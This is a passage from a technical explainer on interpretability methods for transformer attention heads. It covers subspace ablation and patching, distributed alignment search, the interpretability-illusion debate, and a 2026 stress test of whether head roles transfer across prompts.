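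These joint ablations removed whole heads, but the same comparison works for a subspace. One would remove the 125 dimensions from a head once with the rest of the model intact and once after ablating other heads that do the same job. If removing them harms performance only in the second case, the dimensions carry information that the model can use but does not need while the other heads are intact.

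## What does moving a subspace between prompts show?

Ablation removes information from a model, and a drop in performance suggests that the information mattered. Subspace patching replaces the information with that from another prompt, which allows a more specific prediction. If part of a head's query encodes the correct answer's position in a list, copying that part from a prompt whose third option is correct should make the model choose the third option.

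The method needs two prompts, a base and a source, that differ in the property under study. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the base again while replacing only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. If S is the orthogonal projection onto that subspace, the new activation is

a_patched = (I − S) a_base + S a_source

For a single direction v of length 1, this becomes

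a_patched = a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

So the patch adds a multiple of v, which is zero if the two prompts have the same component along v. The arithmetic is the same as for resample ablation, but the predicted result is now a particular new answer rather than just a worse one.

### Patching both parts of a head

If a head has been reduced with a projection P, setting S = P moves the kept subspace between prompts, and S = I − P moves the removed one. If the removed dimensions play no part in the task, moving the kept subspace should have as much effect as moving the whole vector, and moving the removed subspace should have none. Lieberum and colleagues ran a version of the first test on Chinchilla and found that patching three dimensions of the queries and keys changed the answer as much as patching all 128.

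The second test is still needed. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens. On the base prompt, the kept dimensions score the right token 4 points above the other, and the removed dimensions add another 2. The source prompt's query favours the other token by the same amounts. Patching the query then gives:

| Part taken from the source | Lead of the base's token | Attention to the base's token |
|---|---|---|
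| None | 6 | 0.998 |
| Removed dimensions | 2 | 0.88 |
| Kept dimensions | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | −6 | 0.002 |

The removed dimensions supply a third of the lead, but this contribution is visible only in the lead's size. If we count only changed answers, the kept dimensions appear to account for the whole effect.

### Learning which subspace to move

A researcher can also use patches to find the subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. It starts from a hypothesis, in the form of a small algorithm that solves the same task as the network and has a named intermediate variable. In the task with Mary and John, the variable could be whether the repeated name comes first. The search then goes as follows:

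1. Choose a base and a source input. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if its variable had the value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs. Multiply each activation by an orthogonal matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base's result with the source's, undo the rotation, and finish the run.
3. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

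The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a score of 1 on every variable means that every intervention has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. In the original method, the researcher chooses k. A later variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it with a mask.

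Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and must output whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one. They found subspaces for the two comparisons with an IIA of 1.00. The best IIA from a search over groups of individual neurons was 0.60.

They also applied DAS to a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. A subspace for the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", again reached an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation could split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word (an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98). The subspace therefore held the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. Even a perfect IIA can leave open what a subspace encodes.

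A search can also succeed because it has many directions to choose from. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A single head has far fewer dimensions to search, but running the same check on a randomly initialised head would take little compute.

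*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the leftover coordinates in DAS as a causally irrelevant subspace, meant to hold activity that does not affect behaviour. Their irrelevance is part of the hypothesis, and a high IIA does not establish it. In the table above, moving the kept dimensions always changes which token the head prefers, so a researcher could report an IIA of 1 even though the "irrelevant" dimensions supplied a third of the lead.

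### An effect through a direction that carried nothing

A patch can also succeed when the model was not using the property at that location. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and two dimensions are enough to produce it.

Let an activation be (x1, x2) and the output be x1, so the output doesn't depend on x2. The property appears only in x2, which is 1 on some prompts and −1 on others. Since x1 is always 0, the output is 0 on every prompt. Patching from (0, 1) into (0, −1) along v = (1, 1)/√2 changes this. The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the base. The result is (1, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1.

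| Directions taken from the source | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −1) | 0 |
| x1 only | (0, −1) | 0 |
| x2 only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Patching in the other direction gives −1, so the output now tracks the property perfectly, through a coordinate that never carried the property. Makelov and colleagues call x2 causally disconnected, because changing it does not affect the output. They call x1 dormant, because it could affect the output but does not vary with the property on real prompts. The diagonal direction varies with the property because it includes x2, and it affects the output because it includes x1.

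The example also describes an attention head if we treat (x1, x2) as a key and let every query on the task be (1, 0), so that the output is the attention score. Ablation can mislead in this case too, because projecting out the diagonal turns the key (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5) and changes the score from 0 to −0.5. In the intact key, the removed part contributed 0.5, which cancelled the −0.5 from the part that was kept. Ablating a subspace that lies diagonal to the directions a head reads can therefore produce a nonzero score where the intact head's score was zero.

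An attention head's keys are more likely than its values to have disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the hidden layer of each MLP has 3,072 dimensions but writes to a residual stream with only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. A head's output matrix has no such surplus, so a value direction is disconnected only if later layers don't use it. For keys, the queries on a narrow task may point along only a few directions, which would leave most of the key's dimensions disconnected for that task.

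### Where GPT-2 keeps the order of two names

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. The layer 8 MLP lies between the inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the mover heads. But earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched each direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name.

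They measured how far the patch reduced the gap between the two names' logits and how often the model's answer changed. A 100% reduction in the gap makes the names equally likely on average, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely. Neither object is a set of dimensions inside a head.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
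| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the mover heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results resemble the two-dimensional example. Moving one direction had a large effect, while moving the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect. The disconnected part also distinguished the two orders much better than the rest of the direction did. The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so the result was not simply overfitting to the training examples. Subspaces of 100 dimensions showed the same pattern slightly more strongly.

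When a further experiment replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the effect depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything it learned about names.

The residual stream direction passed the same checks. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the mover heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to patch because everything computed earlier at that token has to pass through it, whereas information can go around a head.

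### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist and expect them to be common, but reject the name "illusion". They see the directions as facts about how a network's representations are arranged, and think a method ought to find them.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is to the check that drops the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a network that turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal, and so consider (0, 0, 1) the correct direction. This direction is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the second part does not affect the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the first part alone keeps only 20% of the effect,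 so the check would reject the direction.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the vector reproduces the whole effect. But so does the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. This network outputs a single number that depends on only one direction, and dropping the disconnected part of any vector leaves a vector along that direction. The check therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones here, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP outputs 768 numbers, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescaled the vectors. The fall from 46.7% to 13.5% still needs an explanation.

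They also object to measuring the change in the gap between two logits, because that gap can halve without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They count a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure. Their example is unlike the GPT-2 experiment, where the gap averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Cutting such a gap by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so three shifts of that size would change the answer.

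The original paper's second experiment is easier to criticise. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again depended on the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction fitted to one pair will overfit and supports only the empty hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect appears strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply, so the two sides overlap.

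Researchers still disagree about whether the MLP holds no signal about the names' order or two signals that cancel. The mathematics is consistent with both, as rotating the two-dimensional example by 45 degrees shows. The new coordinates, (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2, both vary with the property, but the output depends on their sum, in which the property cancels. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation less plausible, partly because random weights give the same result and because they doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. They admit that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation, and that they treat components such as heads and MLPs as meaningful units.

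For a reduced head, it helps to patch the whole query, key or value before patching a subspace of it. If patching the whole vector doesn't change the answer but patching a subspace does, the head contains at most contributions that cancel out, and its copy of the property has no net effect on the answer for those prompts.

### One direction in one head

Wu and colleagues also trained a single direction for the order of the names in each attention head of GPT-2's layer 8, and every head scored an IIA of 0%. One direction in the layer's combined attention output scored about 48%. Heads 6 and 10, both inhibition heads, mattered most, but together they scored below 20%. They conclude that the information is spread across the layer's heads.

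A head can contribute to a signal and still score 0%. Merullo and colleagues saw modest drops after deleting one direction from an inhibition head, and drops of that size would rarely change an answer by themselves. The IIA of a single head therefore cannot distinguish a small share of a signal from no share, and the head's removed subspace is likely to hold an even smaller share.

### A stress test of head roles

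Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how well patching agrees with other kinds of evidence. Quirke used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers, dates, and times. For each model and kind of question, Quirke searched for heads whose removal harmed performance on that kind more than on the others, then moved whole heads in nearly all the tests.

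Questions about times, such as what the time will be three hours after a given hour, show how the four kinds of evidence can diverge in Qwen:

| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the five selected heads to zero | Right answer's log-probability falls by 1.875 nats, against at most 0.486 for other questions |
| Decodability | Read the kind of question from selected heads | Accuracy of 0.77–0.91 across question types |
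| Same-prompt repair | Restore the leading head's own activations at the prompt's tokens | Repairs 0.82 of the ablation damage |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the leading head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | Source answer's log-probability rises by 1.209 |

Moving the subspace carried over something broad about the source prompt, with no sign of a separate instruction to add. The score for the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer more than three times as likely. But a control source that asked for the same operation as the target, in a different surface form, raised the corresponding score by 1.338, and scores for unrelated answers in a suitable format rose too. This result is perhaps unsurprising for a head in the first layer, whose input contains little more than the identity and position of each token.

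The study's other controls rule out further explanations. One patches from a prompt that has the same answer but needs a different computation, which tests whether the patch just promotes a familiar answer. Another patches a prompt with its own activations, which should change nothing. A random change of matched size tests whether the effect comes from general disturbance. Quirke also requires the patch to change both the answer's score and which answer ranks first.

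None of the heads or sets of heads tested this way met that standard. In Mistral, restoring one head repaired all the damage on questions about dates, yet moving its activations to another prompt changed the source answer's score by only 0.001. In Llama, moving the activations of a head with 0.95 repair on comparisons lowered the score by 0.21 instead of raising it. The probes were little help in choosing heads, because random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well as the selected ones.

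Quirke tested a subspace made up of the second to fifth singular directions of one Qwen head's activations, which responded to several kinds of ordering, including numbers, letters and dates. Moving only this subspace between prompts raised the source's answer somewhat on ordering questions. Adding a strengthened version of the signal to the residual stream in a later layer raised that answer by 0.222 nats. This changed no answers on ten prompts where the model was close to undecided, and sources that shared the answer could have a comparable effect. The subspace affects the output, but these results are weak evidence that it carries a particular comparison.

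### How much a failed transfer rules out

The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question. Each kind of question had 25 items in fixed templates, and Quirke does not report a complete set of confidence intervals for the head transfers. More importantly, it is unclear whether the method would have detected a portable instruction if one existed.

Quirke therefore tried the method on states known to work. In Qwen, adding a vector that encodes a comparison task to a prompt with no clear instruction raised success from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract. One developed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream, and patching that signal produced the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for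 the strongest random control. The other two developed no strong signal of this kind, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

The failed transfers tried to move an attention head's state against an explicit instruction in a large model, and neither success did this. Quirke therefore does not claim that portable instructions are absent. Heads can hold them in at least some tasks, since the filter heads' queries carried a condition such as "is a fruit" from one list to another.

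### Reading a transfer of the removed dimensions

If moving only the removed dimensions of a head pushes the output toward the source's answer, the model can respond to what differs between the prompts in those dimensions. To show that it normally does so, the researcher must also show that the effect remains without the part of the subspace that no query or later layer reads, and that moving the whole head has an effect in the same direction. Controls for shared answers and shared computations help establish which property moved. Together, these results would show that the model used the subspace on that task, even if ablating it did not reduce performance because other dimensions held the same information.

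A failed transfer is weaker evidence, because it shows only that changing those dimensions did not produce the source's answer while the rest of the model still followed the base prompt. The kept dimensions and the other heads still favour the base's answer, and their effect may outweigh that of a subspace the model does use. Measuring the lead, as well as counting changed answers, can reveal such a contribution. Two other tests can also reveal it: patching the same property in several heads at once, or moving the removed dimensions together with the kept ones and checking whether the removed ones add anything.

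A patch's failure to change the answer is much more informative if the same patch succeeds elsewhere. Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads allow this test, because the three kept directions are nearly sufficient for the labels A to D but not for random letters. Suppose moving the other 125 dimensions of the queries and keys shifted the answer with random letters but not with A to D. This would show that the method can detect those dimensions' contribution, so the null result on A to D would be good evidence that the heads do not need them there.
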